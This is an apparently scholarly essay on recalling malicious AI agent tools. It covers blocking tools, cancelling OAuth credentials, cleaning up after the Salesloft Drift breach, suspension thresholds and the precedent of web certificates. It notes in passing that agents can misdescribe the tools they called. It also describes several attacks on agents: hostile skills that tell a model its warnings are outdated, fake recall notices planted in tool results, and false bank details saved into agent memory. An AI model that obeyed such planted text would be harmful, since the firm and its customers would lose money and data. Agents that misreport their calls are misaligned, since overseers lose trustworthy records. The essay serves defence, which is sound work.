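Some of these failures will shrink as models improve, though that may not justify leaving the whole problem to the model. The model's great advantage is that it can notice a danger nobody has reported. No list could have named `postmark-mcp` on the day it began stealing email. A model that reads a new tool description and finds a demand for passwords can refuse at once, even when the programmer has no administrator or the tool is so obscure that no researcher will ever look at it.

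Revocation at the model only works if the model can detect the danger. Even a more intelligent model would have found nothing wrong with `postmark-mcp` unless it had read the package's source. A hosted service has no source to read. AIR Security's `brand-landingpage` skill was hard to fault even for a person who knew what it was.

An attacker can also try to persuade the model to ignore a warning by writing in a hostile skill that the warning is out of date or applies to another product. Such text has no effect on a deny list. If models avoided any tool that they had read was dangerous, a dishonest competitor might also be able to drive customers away from Letterbox by publishing false warnings about it.

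A block in the scaffold is easier to prove than a refusal by the model. The accounting firm can look up Letterbox in its deny list, test that the scaffold refuses the call, and show an auditor who added the entry. A model's refusal yesterday is weaker evidence that it will refuse today. Bagmar and Saraf ran 72 combinations of trap, scaffold and model ten times each, and in 16 of them the agent caught the trap in some runs and missed it in others. The agent's own account can't replace a log, since Hao and Tan note that agents can leave out or misdescribe the tools they called. They judged their own tests from records of the actual calls.

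These objections seem strong enough to rule out relying on the model alone for revocation, but not to rule out using it as a source of warnings. Ordinary software should block any tool already identified as dangerous, and the model should report anything that looks wrong with the others. Even a model that lacks the judgement to refuse a tool could help in this way. For example, the agent that read npm's deprecation notice would have helped its user by mentioning it.

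## Recall: notifying users, withdrawing credentials and repairing damage

Blocking Letterbox stops the accounting firm's agent from calling the tool. But if Letterbox was stealing email, the thief may still be able to open the mailbox, and Letterbox's other customers may not know that anything is wrong. A recall also deals with these problems. Somebody stops the supply, tells the people who already have the product, gives them a remedy, and checks how many have used it.

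### How recalls work for cars and other goods

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) with a plan for a free remedy. It must write to owners within 60 days of that report, even if no repair is ready, and write again when one is. It then tells NHTSA how many cars it has repaired, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

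These reports make it possible to measure how well recalls work. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The calculation excludes vehicles that owners could no longer bring in, such as scrapped or stolen ones. So about four in ten vehicles still hadn't been repaired more than a year after a free repair became available. NHTSA relies on the manufacturers' own counts, which it can't verify.

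The rate was much higher for newer cars, at 84% among recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest car was no more than three years old. NHTSA suggests this is because newer cars still go back to dealers for servicing, and the dealers know how to reach the owners.

Prompt repairs also seem to raise completion rates. Recalls with a repair available within 60 days reached roughly 80% completion, while those that took a year reached roughly 50%. Other factors may explain part of this gap, since the large Takata airbag recall involved old cars and a shortage of parts. But delay was still one of the three best predictors of completion when NHTSA considered it together with the car's age and manufacturer.

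The US Food and Drug Administration grades recalls of medicines and medical devices by severity, which NHTSA does not do for its recalls. Class I covers products that could well cause serious injury or death, Class II those that may cause temporary or reversible harm, and Class III those unlikely to harm anyone. Recalls of agent tools could use a similar scale, because a user who learns only that a registry has "deleted" a tool can't tell whether it was removed for theft or simply retired. The grade would have to be rough, since the same mail tool is much more dangerous to a firm whose agent also reads payroll records.

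### What is missing for agent tools

Registries and scaffold makers can already stop the supply of a dangerous tool, at least partly, but they are much worse at notifying users, withdrawing credentials and repairing damage.

It is hard to notify users because registries often don't know who has a tool. npm counts downloads of the Letterbox package, but people can download it without an account, so npm doesn't know whom to contact. Hosted Letterbox has an account for every customer, so its operator could email them all within an hour, provided the operator is honest and still controls its systems.

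A scaffold's maker could reach people more reliably by showing a message in the product itself. The message should come through a channel that tools can't write to. Otherwise, an attacker could put a false recall notice in a web page or tool result that offers malware as the replacement, and an agent might install it.

A publisher can correct a flawed tool, but the firm has to replace a malicious one with another publisher's tool, which its agent has never used. Unlike an ordinary program, the agent may adapt by reading the new tool's description, without anyone rewriting code. But the new tool may send a message immediately where Letterbox saved a draft, and it will need its own review and mailbox access. If the firm doesn't replace the malicious tool, the agent may look for a mail tool itself and pick an abandoned one, as the agents in Glow Labs' transcripts did.

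Nobody checks whether tool recalls are completed. NHTSA measures completion of car recalls by dividing the number of repaired cars by the number of recalled cars still in use. For the Letterbox package, nobody knows how many affected installations have been fixed or how many are still in use, and download counts can't replace either number.

The company that hosts the mailboxes could do better, because it can see which customers have given Letterbox access, write to them, and count how many have since cancelled that access. It can also cancel the access itself. When a tool is dangerous mainly because of one credential, the company that accepts the credential is probably best placed to run the recall. Salesforce was in roughly that position in August 2025.

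### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their customer records, so that details from a chat could be added to them automatically.

The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. The customer approves the connection once, and Salesforce gives Drift two tokens. The access token usually expires soon. The refresh token lasts longer, and Drift uses it to get new access tokens without asking the customer again. Anyone who copies both can read the same records as Drift, from any computer, unless the customer has set further restrictions.

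According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker used the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that Drift held for its customers. Google's report on the thefts that followed, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attacker copied large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) gives exact times for some of the later steps.

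| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses Drift's tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
| 26 August | Google publishes its account, and Salesforce posts a public notice |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables Drift's connection for all customers |
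| 28 August, later | Salesforce disables every other Salesloft app, and Google disables Drift's connection to its Workspace email |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's apps, except Drift |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Salesforce said in its notice of 26 August that the breach affected a small number of customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The number of actual victims probably lies between these two figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and the 22 exclude any victim that did not disclose the breach.

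Salesloft's first notice to customers wrongly said that the problem didn't affect companies that hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised.

Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Investigators later found that the intrusion lasted until 5 September, so customers who reconnected may have given new tokens to a service that an attacker could still enter. Salesloft doesn't report that anyone stole the new tokens, but vendors shouldn't ask customers to reconnect a recalled tool until investigators know how the attacker got in.

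#### One customer's losses

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of the breach. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

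Salesloft cancelled the tokens three days after the attackers finished copying Cloudflare's tickets. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach three days later.

Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support tickets, so Cloudflare searched the stolen text for them. It found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It wrote to the affected customers on 2 September, sixteen days after the theft. Cloudflare could cancel only the tokens it had issued, so customers had to change any passwords for other companies' services that were in their tickets, and may not have known to do so until Cloudflare wrote to them.

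### Cancelling a credential

For hosted Letterbox, the most important credential is the one the mailbox provider issued to Letterbox. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to cancel such a token. The application that holds the token sends it to a special address at the company that issued it, which then stops accepting it. Cancelling a refresh token should also end the access tokens that came from the same approval, if the issuer supports this. The change is supposed to be immediate, though Lodderstedt and colleagues note that it may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others.

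This method depends on Letterbox to send the request. A thief has no reason to send it, so the accounting firm would have to cancel the access in the mailbox provider's own settings. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a company's security software send the request instead. The draft cancels all of a user's tokens at once, so the bookkeeper would also have to sign in again to everything else that used the mailbox. That seems acceptable in an emergency, although it would be better if the software could cancel the tokens of just one application.

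Some tools use an API key, a fixed password for software, instead of an OAuth token. Salesloft dealt with Drift's OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel each key themselves in each service. Similarly, uninstalling the local Letterbox package doesn't cancel its mailbox key.

#### Tokens that expire sooner

A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it expires quickly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens for remote MCP servers. It also requires refresh tokens to change with each use when the program holding them can't keep a secret, as with an app on a laptop. If a thief and the real program both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt shows that somebody has copied it.

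These rules would have helped only a little with Drift. The attacker also had the refresh tokens and could have kept requesting new access tokens. Even a ten-minute access token would have been enough for the final theft from Cloudflare. The MCP rules also cover only the token that the firm's scaffold uses to reach Letterbox, while the mailbox provider decides how long Letterbox's own token lasts.

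#### Tokens that work in only one place

The attacker also tried a Drift token at Okta, a company that sells login systems, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company accepted connections to Salesforce only from approved internet addresses, and the attacker's wasn't one of them. This is the best evidence from the incident that a precaution worked, though Okta has a commercial interest in reporting it.

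Few companies limit requests to an approved list of machines. According to CyberScoop, someone has to set up these restrictions by hand, with help from every supplier involved. Okta adds that many online services don't offer them. The restrictions also wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from the tool's own machines, because those are on the approved list.

Okta recommends another method, DPoP, which ties each token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In the Drift case, the attacker was inside the systems of the company that held the tokens and also took other secrets from there. DPoP would have prevented the thefts only if Drift had kept its keys somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

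#### Signals between services

Google disabled Drift's connection to Workspace eight days after Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce tokens. A shared warning system could shorten such delays. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for sending security warnings between services. One of them, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), lets a service announce that it has ended a session, so that other services that receive the message can cut off access too. The foundation says CAEP covers "human or robotic users", as well as devices and applications, so it could in principle carry warnings about an agent or a tool.

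The accounting firm's login system, for example, might send out a message that Letterbox is no longer trusted. The mailbox provider and the payroll service would each check who sent the message and cancel Letterbox's access, so nobody at the firm would have to remember every service Letterbox was connected to.

Both sides must support the same messages, and the work of building that support is unfinished. An additional profile, meant to make different products' use of CAEP compatible, went out for public review in July 2026. In September the working group agreed to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

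A signal is also limited to what the sender knows. On 20 August, Salesloft believed that the problem affected only Salesforce, so it might have sent Google no signal, or even told Google that Workspace was safe.

### What a blocked tool leaves behind

Suppose the firm has blocked Letterbox everywhere and cancelled its access to the mailbox. Four kinds of damage can remain:

| What remains | Example | What the firm has to do |
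|---|---|---|
| Copied secrets | A payroll password in an email that Letterbox copied | Replace the password |
| Changed settings | A mailbox rule that forwards every invoice to the attacker | Delete the rule |
| Saved instructions | A note in the agent's memory giving a false bank account for payments | Delete the note and start a new session |
| Completed actions | An email telling Northgate to pay into that account | Phone Northgate |

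The forwarding rule belongs to the mailbox, so it keeps working after Letterbox loses access. Any program Letterbox has put on the bookkeeper's computer can also stay active. Unit 42 found scheduled tasks that were still active after users had removed malicious skills.

Saved instructions are a problem specific to agents. Many scaffolds keep a memory, which is text saved in one session and loaded into later ones so that the agent doesn't have to relearn the same facts. A malicious tool can return text that leads the agent to save a false fact, such as the wrong bank details. The agent then reads the note weeks later with no sign that it came from Letterbox. A block list won't remove the note, because it only blocks tools. The replacement mail tool would send the false bank details to customers as Letterbox had, even though the new tool works correctly.

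Erasing the whole memory would remove the note, along with everything useful the agent had saved. If the scaffold keeps dated copies of the memory, the firm can restore one from before it connected Letterbox. Otherwise, somebody has to read the notes and should check any account number against a record that the agent can't change, because a false number looks much like a real one.

### Cleaning up after Letterbox

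The right order depends on the danger. Suppose hosted Letterbox has been copying the bookkeeper's email for an unknown time. The steps below adapt what Google recommended to Drift's customers and what Cloudflare did, with additions for the agent:

1. **Cancel Letterbox's access at the mailbox provider.** This comes before the block in the scaffold, because Letterbox can read the mailbox without any call from the agent.
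2. **Block Letterbox in every scaffold and at the gateway, and stop running sessions.** The firm should switch the tool off without deleting its files, to keep the evidence.
3. **Save the logs.** Some services delete logs after a few weeks, and an attacker may delete others. The firm should also save the agent's conversations and the tool descriptions it received.
4. **Find every agent and person that used Letterbox.** Settings files show who has it now, and older network logs may show who had it before. Okta argues that most organisations can't list all the applications connected to their data, in which case this step could take longest.
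5. **Work out what Letterbox read, sent and changed.** The firm should assume the worst about any period for which it has no logs.
6. **Search the exposed email for secrets and replace them.** Google suggested searching for words such as "password", "secret" and "key", and for the letters that begin an Amazon cloud key.
7. **Undo the changes.** The firm checks the mailbox's forwarding rules, the scaffold's settings, the agent's memory and any scheduled tasks.
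8. **Correct what the agent told other people, and warn those whose information was in the email.** Northgate should hear about a false bank account by phone on the first day, even if the other steps have barely begun.
9. **Connect a replacement and check the result.** The firm tests that the old credential no longer works, and watches for any computer that still tries to reach Letterbox.

Cloudflare went further and disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, including those with no known problem, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets. A small accounting firm might not be able to work for a week without its other tools, so it could reasonably do this only for services whose passwords had passed through the mailbox.

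#### Which logs answer which question

No single log covers the whole incident:

| Log | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's conversations and tool calls | The firm, or the scaffold's maker | What the agent read from Letterbox and asked it to do |
| Mailbox access log | The mailbox provider | What Letterbox's credential did, and from which internet addresses |
| Network log | The firm | Which computers contacted Letterbox |
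| History of the agent's memory and settings | The firm, if the scaffold keeps one | When a false note or setting appeared |

The log of the agent's own calls can be badly misleading, even though it is the natural place to look first. It would show the bookkeeper's agent sending one polite reminder to Northgate. If Letterbox used its own credential to download the rest of the mailbox that night, only the mailbox provider's log would show it. The hidden copies of emails that `postmark-mcp` sent were likewise absent from the agent's calls.

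Checking IP addresses is often the quickest way to find a theft in the provider's log. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift normally used and told its partners to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. The firm could ask Letterbox for such a list, but if Letterbox itself is behind the theft, the malicious requests will come from the usual addresses. The firm would then have to look for unusual amounts of reading, or for reading at times when no agent was running.

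Google and Cloudflare made no recommendations about conversations or memory, because the attacker had used Drift's tokens directly and did not need to mislead an AI model. When the threat is a hostile tool description or skill, the firm needs both records to determine which instructions the agent received, and therefore which of its later actions to distrust.

An agent is well suited to searching thousands of emails for passwords, and it could follow exact instructions in a recall notice, such as deleting a forwarding rule with a specific name. The firm should use a new agent with an empty memory and no access to the suspect tool, and have a person approve each deletion.

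### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A recall could protect close to 100% of users from further theft if the tool is hosted, or if it runs locally but needs a credential from somebody else. Salesforce, for example, cut Drift off for every customer without needing any of them to respond to a notice. A carmaker usually can't disable a defective car remotely, so it has to persuade the owner to bring it in, and about four in ten owners don't, at least in the first year or so.

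The clean-up still depends on each customer. Salesforce could not replace a password that a customer had pasted into a support ticket, or find out whether the attacker had used it elsewhere. Completion rates for these tasks may therefore be no better than for car recalls. A registry that counted only the copies it had disabled would greatly overstate a recall's success.

Remote disabling can also do harm. On 28 August, Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's apps, although it had evidence against only Drift. Customers could not move contacts or sales activity between the two systems until 7 September at the earliest. Some of Salesloft's forecasting features stopped, and its staff had to help customers reconcile records that no longer matched before switching each connection back on. Investigators eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft application itself.

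That doesn't make the decision wrong, since Salesforce couldn't have known the result in advance and the attacker had been inside the GitHub account of the company that made all those apps. But it shows that users can lose ten days of ordinary work to a recall even if their tool turns out to be sound.

Agents can make such an interruption harder to notice. Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep running during the disconnection, using data from before it. One agent kept summarising sales deals from the last copy of the data it had received. An error message alerts users to missing data, but a fluent summary of ten-day-old records looks the same as a current one. When a recall cuts off a source of data, the scaffold should show both the agent and its user how old the remaining data is.

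Sometimes a narrower restriction is enough. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records that, also in August 2025, the company began requiring a person's confirmation for eight of its AI agents' standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, to reduce the danger from planted instructions. Customers could still use these actions but had to approve them more often, and they had to add the confirmation step themselves to any actions they had built. A scaffold could likewise require a person to confirm each reminder the bookkeeper sends through a flawed Letterbox until the corrected version arrives. This would not help if Letterbox were stealing the mail.

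## How fast revocation must work, and when to revoke on suspicion

If Letterbox is stealing mail, its customers keep losing email until the last agent stops using it. The time between the first theft and the last harmful call has five stages:

| Stage | It ends when |
|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody reports the tool |
| Decision | A registry, or another party that can act, decides to revoke it |
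| Publication | The decision appears in a public record |
| Propagation | The record reaches the catalogues and scaffolds that rely on it |
| Enforcement | The last of those scaffolds refuses to call the tool |

When attackers hijacked LiteLLM in March 2026, detecting the attack and deciding how to respond each took a little over an hour, which was fairly quick. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025).

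Eight days passed between the malicious release of `postmark-mcp` and Koi's public warning, and it isn't clear how much of that time passed before Koi detected the problem. Koi says its software caught the hidden copying "the moment" version 1.0.16 introduced it. If so, Koi spent most of the eight days investigating and writing to the developer. But Koi sells that software and doesn't give the date of the first alert.

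### Nine more hours after the registry acts

Suppose a registry marks `postmark-mcp` as deleted at 12:00. A marketplace copies the registry's records once an hour, so it may not show the change until 13:00. The agents check the marketplace only when they start an eight-hour session. An agent that started just before 13:00 would keep the tool until almost 21:00, almost nine hours after the registry marked it as deleted.

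Koi guessed that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which is 125 to 625 an hour. At that rate, the thief would receive another 1,125 to 5,625 emails over nine hours.

This calculation assumes that Koi's guess is right, although the package's download counts suggest that it is too high. It also assumes that every agent started its session at the worst moment. If sessions start at random times and run back to back, the average delay is four and a half hours, and the loss is half as large. Finally, it assumes that the mail is spread evenly over 24 hours. If the agents send everything in an eight-hour working day, a badly timed gap could expose the whole day's mail, while a gap overnight might expose none.

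At best, every scaffold drops a deleted tool once it sees the record. Even then, revocation never reaches a copy that doesn't check a list, which was the problem with installed copies of the real package in 2025.

Under the same assumptions, faster revocation at different points would have these effects:

| What happens after the decision | Longest delay | Further emails stolen |
|---|---|---|
| The registry deletes the listing, as above | 9 hours | 1,125 to 5,625 |
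| The registry also sends deletions to marketplaces at once | 8 hours | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| The scaffold checks the marketplace's hourly copy before every call | 1 hour | 125 to 625 |
| The scaffold checks the registry's own record before every call | Seconds | Almost none |
| Postmark cancels the credentials | Seconds | Almost none, even from copies that check no list |

Sending deletions out faster saves little if agents then ignore them for eight hours. Checking before every call saves much more.

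Revoking the tool at the model would probably not have helped. The attacker had copied Postmark's own code, so the legitimate and malicious servers would have given the model much the same tool definition. A block based on that definition would have either missed the malicious server or blocked both.

Koi guessed that the thief had received 24,000 to 120,000 emails in the eight days before the warning. Removing the nine-hour delay would have cut the total by less than 5%. For LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined after two and a half hours, a nine-hour delay would have made up most of the exposure. Fast propagation therefore helps most with tools that many people watch, because somebody is likely to detect the danger early.

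### Deliveries that stop nothing

Other copies can outlast a deletion by much more than an hour. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in the main mirrors of PyPI, which keep their own copies of its packages. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examines malicious modules for the programming language Go, whose users can fetch code through a proxy that stores copies. At least 1,577 malicious items became available through the proxy before they disappeared from GitHub. For one group, the researchers could still get some of the code from the proxy about a month after confirming that it was missing from GitHub.

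Confirmation that a revocation was delivered doesn't prove that tool calls have stopped. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent revocations to two relay servers. Each relay served four gateways, which passed tool calls to a file service and a database. Both relays acknowledged and stored the message, but the experimenters had cut one relay's connection to its gateways. Those four gateways received 112 of the 225 calls and let all of them through.

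That proportion reflects how Liu and colleagues divided the calls, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the sender would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In another test, an agent chose its own calls after the revocation. The gateways allowed 344 calls while the connection was cut, and those calls made 145 changes to files and databases. When the connection was working, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

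Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed the block and separate checks of the files and database find no further changes. A public registry can't meet this standard because it has no list of the scaffolds that use a tool. The accounting firm could meet it for its own gateway and laptops.

### Suspending a tool during an inquiry

A registry often has to decide whether to suspend a tool, as PyPI does with quarantine, before it knows whether the tool is malicious. Three quantities determine whether this is worthwhile:

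- *p* is the probability that the tool is malicious.
- *h* is the harm it does each hour if it is malicious and stays available.
- *c* is the cost of each hour's outage if it is harmless.

Leaving the tool available costs *p* × *h* an hour on average, and suspending it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Suspension is therefore cheaper when *p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c* / (*h* + *c*)

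Suppose a malicious Letterbox would do $50,000 of harm an hour and an outage would cost its customers $2,000 an hour. The registry should suspend Letterbox if the probability that it is malicious exceeds 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4%, so it should suspend Letterbox even if it is 95% likely to be harmless. This threshold doesn't depend on how long the inquiry takes, because both costs grow in proportion to its length.

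When automated detectors flag new uploads, they can be right well over 4% of the time. In a 37-day trial on PyPI packages, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a daily average of 2.48 malicious packages found and two false alarms, so about 55% of the alerts were right. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 144 packages, of which reviewers confirmed 113, or 78%. Acting on its 31 false alarms would also have done little harm, because 25 of those packages were test demos and six were pranks.

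Suspending an established tool on suspicion is harder to justify. *One Detector Fits All* also ran its detector on 1,596 packages that a large software company was using, at a setting that raised alarms much more readily. It averaged 1.24 false alarms a day, or about 46 over the trial. If one real attack had come in that time, only about 2% of the alerts would have been right, which is below the threshold. An outage would also do more harm, because people depended on these packages. Automatic suspension looks reasonable for a newly uploaded skill, but suspending a tool with many users usually needs a second piece of evidence.

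#### Harm that comes all at once

The harm from many malicious tools varies over time, although the rule assumes it is the same every hour. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked during installation. Suspending such a package protects people who haven't installed it, but somebody who installed it yesterday may already have had their passwords stolen. For that person, changing the passwords is more urgent than getting the package removed from the registry.

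When harm is uneven over time, the same formula works with totals for the whole inquiry. A 12-hour outage at $2,000 an hour costs $24,000. If the tool has already stolen nearly everything it can reach and could do only $6,000 more harm, the threshold for revoking it rises to 24,000 / (24,000 + 6,000), or 80%.

The attacker who stole Cloudflare's support tickets copied them in about three minutes. If a tool can do most of its damage that quickly, waiting an hour for a second opinion may remove most of the benefit of suspending it.

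#### Agents in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Suppose the accounting firm's agent has sent half of its supplier payments but not yet recorded them. If the scaffold cuts it off, the next agent may pay those suppliers twice.

The damage from stopping the agent abruptly is a one-off cost, which the firm pays whether or not the tool is malicious. The firm should suspend when *p* is greater than (*C* + *s*) / (*H* + *C*), where *p* is the probability that the tool is malicious, *s* is the cost of stopping, *H* is the total harm and *C* is the total outage cost. For a one-hour inquiry with the earlier figures and $10,000 of damage from stopping, the threshold rises from 4% to 23%. If stopping would do more damage than the malicious tool could, the firm shouldn't stop the agent abruptly.

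A better option may be to refuse new tasks and let the agent reach a safe point, if it can get there without the suspect tool. Developers could mark these points in advance.

Cutting the agent off may not stop work it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has already queued a message and made a reservation with another service. The controller cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. In the paper's small test suite, a scheduled action still went through when the task was only cancelled. It failed only when the service that would carry it out also refused anything approved under the old permission. So besides stopping the agent, the firm may need to ask its bank to hold payments.

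#### False reports from rivals

At a 4% threshold, a registry would accept about 25 wrongful suspensions for every correct one. Letterbox's competitors could exploit this by reporting Letterbox as malicious every week. False reports could also cause the registry to miss real warnings. If 99 of every 100 reports were false, *p* for an ordinary report would be 1%, which is below the threshold, so the registry would ignore the true one.

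Responders can estimate *p* from who is reporting. In 2024 PyPI suggested automatic quarantine after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user. The system would count at most one report from ordinary users, so a competitor with a hundred accounts could not trigger a quarantine alone. Reports also need to be independent, because two researchers who have read the same blog post provide little more evidence than one.

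The cost *c* should include the damage to an honest publisher, who may lose customers for good. A registry that counts only its users' lost hours will suspend tools too readily.

### Wrongful takedowns

On 26 February 2025, Microsoft removed Material Theme, an extension that changes how VS Code looks, and automatically uninstalled it from millions of users' editors. Outside researchers had reported malicious code, and Microsoft's own researchers believed they had confirmed it. According to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*, the company also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, whose extensions had been installed more than 13 million times. Two weeks later, Microsoft restored the theme and apologised.

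Astorino said that Microsoft had never asked for an explanation and that the cause was an outdated dependency, which could be fixed "in 30 seconds". The theme's code was obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read), which probably made both groups of researchers suspicious. Microsoft (2025) later advised publishers that readable code is much less likely to cause a false alarm.

On 23 July 2025, npm blocked `stylus`, a package used to build websites, after an account associated with it published an unrelated malicious package. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes about 12 hours of failed builds. After a social media campaign, the maintainers got the package restored by working with GitHub and npm. Companies that kept their own copies of npm packages had a much shorter outage or none.

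Suspension may have been a reasonable first step in both cases, since an account that has just published malware is good grounds for suspicion. Correcting it so slowly was the larger mistake. At $2,000 an hour, a 12-hour outage costs $24,000 and a two-week outage costs $672,000. A registry should re-estimate *p* as evidence arrives and lift the suspension once *p* falls below the threshold, which requires somebody to contact the publisher on the first day.

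The registry must also reserve the suspended tool's name. In January 2018, npm mistakenly removed a user's account for about 40 minutes, and other people published replacements for eleven of the missing packages. Ten were exact copies and one contained text from the Bible, but an attacker could have published malware under those names. For `stylus`, npm put a placeholder under the name.

### The precedent of web certificates

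Websites have dealt with urgent revocation for many years. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities (CAs) issue these certificates. If a thief steals the key, the thief may be able to impersonate the bank until the certificate expires or browsers learn that the CA has revoked it.

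The CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser makers, sets the deadlines for revoking certificates. Its rules once gave CAs 24 hours to revoke for any of 15 problems. Its *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the time for less urgent ones. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a CA has 24 hours if it has evidence that somebody has stolen the key, and up to five days for problems such as inaccurate information. Within 24 hours, the CA must also give a preliminary finding to the certificate's holder and the person who reported the problem. Microsoft's dispute with Astorino might have ended much sooner under a rule like that.

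CAs have missed both deadlines. In May 2024, DigiCert, a large CA, said it would not revoke all of one faulty batch of certificates within five days. Later that year, several of its major customers had acute difficulty replacing certificates within 24 hours, and DigiCert delayed that revocation too, according to a public incident record, Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert*. A mailing-list post, *issuance to subscribers who cannot tolerate prompt revocation*, blames many such delays on customers who couldn't replace their certificates in time or wouldn't pay for the ability to do so.

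Firms with no replacement ready would probably resist a short deadline for agent tools in the same way. The certificate rules now require each CA to have a plan for mass revocation and to test it every year. A tool registry could run a similar drill by publishing a harmless tool, revoking it and counting how many participating scaffolds still call it an hour later.

The two systems differ over suspension. Certificate authorities are not allowed to list a certificate as suspended, and revocation is permanent. This makes sense when the site can get a new certificate for the same name. Letterbox's customers can't replace a mail tool as easily, so a reversible step is more useful for them.

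#### Failing open and failing closed

A browser can check with the CA whether a certificate is still valid, but sometimes it gets no response. If the browser connects anyway, the check fails open, which browser developers call soft-fail. If it refuses the connection, the check fails closed, or hard-fails.

Browsers that made these checks failed open. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains why. Connections are unreliable, and a hotel's wifi login page may use a certificate while the network blocks the service that checks it. If every browser failed closed, an attacker could also take down many websites by overloading one CA's checking service.

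But failing open made the checks nearly useless. An attacker who can use a stolen key usually controls the victim's connection, so they can also block the check. ImperialViolet (2012) compared this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, typically taking about 0.3 seconds. Chrome stopped making most of them and instead sent its users a daily list of the most important revocations.

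Failing open is less dangerous for many agent tools, because a hostile remote server normally can't interfere with the scaffold's connection to a block list. ImperialViolet makes a similar exception for programs that arrive by email, because the attacker would have to intercept the check as well as send the program. A malicious local package runs on the user's computer and might block the check, so the scaffold should consult the list before starting the package.

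The suspension rule also helps decide what a scaffold should do when it can't reach the list. Suppose the list covers 20,000 tools and grows by ten a day. The chance that a particular tool joined it during a one-hour interruption is about 1 in 48,000, far below 4%, so the scaffold should carry on with its last saved copy. But if one computer can't reach the list all day while others can, somebody may be tampering with it, and refusing calls that send mail or move money becomes more reasonable.

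### Permission that expires unless renewed

A certificate that lasts only a few days hardly needs revoking, because the CA can decline to issue the next one. The web is slowly moving toward shorter lifetimes. Most certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, still last 90 days, but industry rules will set a maximum of 47 days from March 2029, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt also offers six-day certificates, which suit sites with fully automated renewal. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that these are optional and that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default.

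Permission to use a tool could expire in the same way. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. An agent has to request a new token when the old one expires, and the request fails if somebody has revoked the agent's permission. The repeated requests add some delay.

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further by requiring a short-lived permission for each sensitive call to a remote tool. A separate program first checks that the service is still running the expected software, which helps because a firm can't pin hosted Letterbox to a reviewed version. If any check fails, the call is blocked. In a simulation, the 95th-percentile delay for permitted calls was 25.7% longer than with ordinary authorisation.

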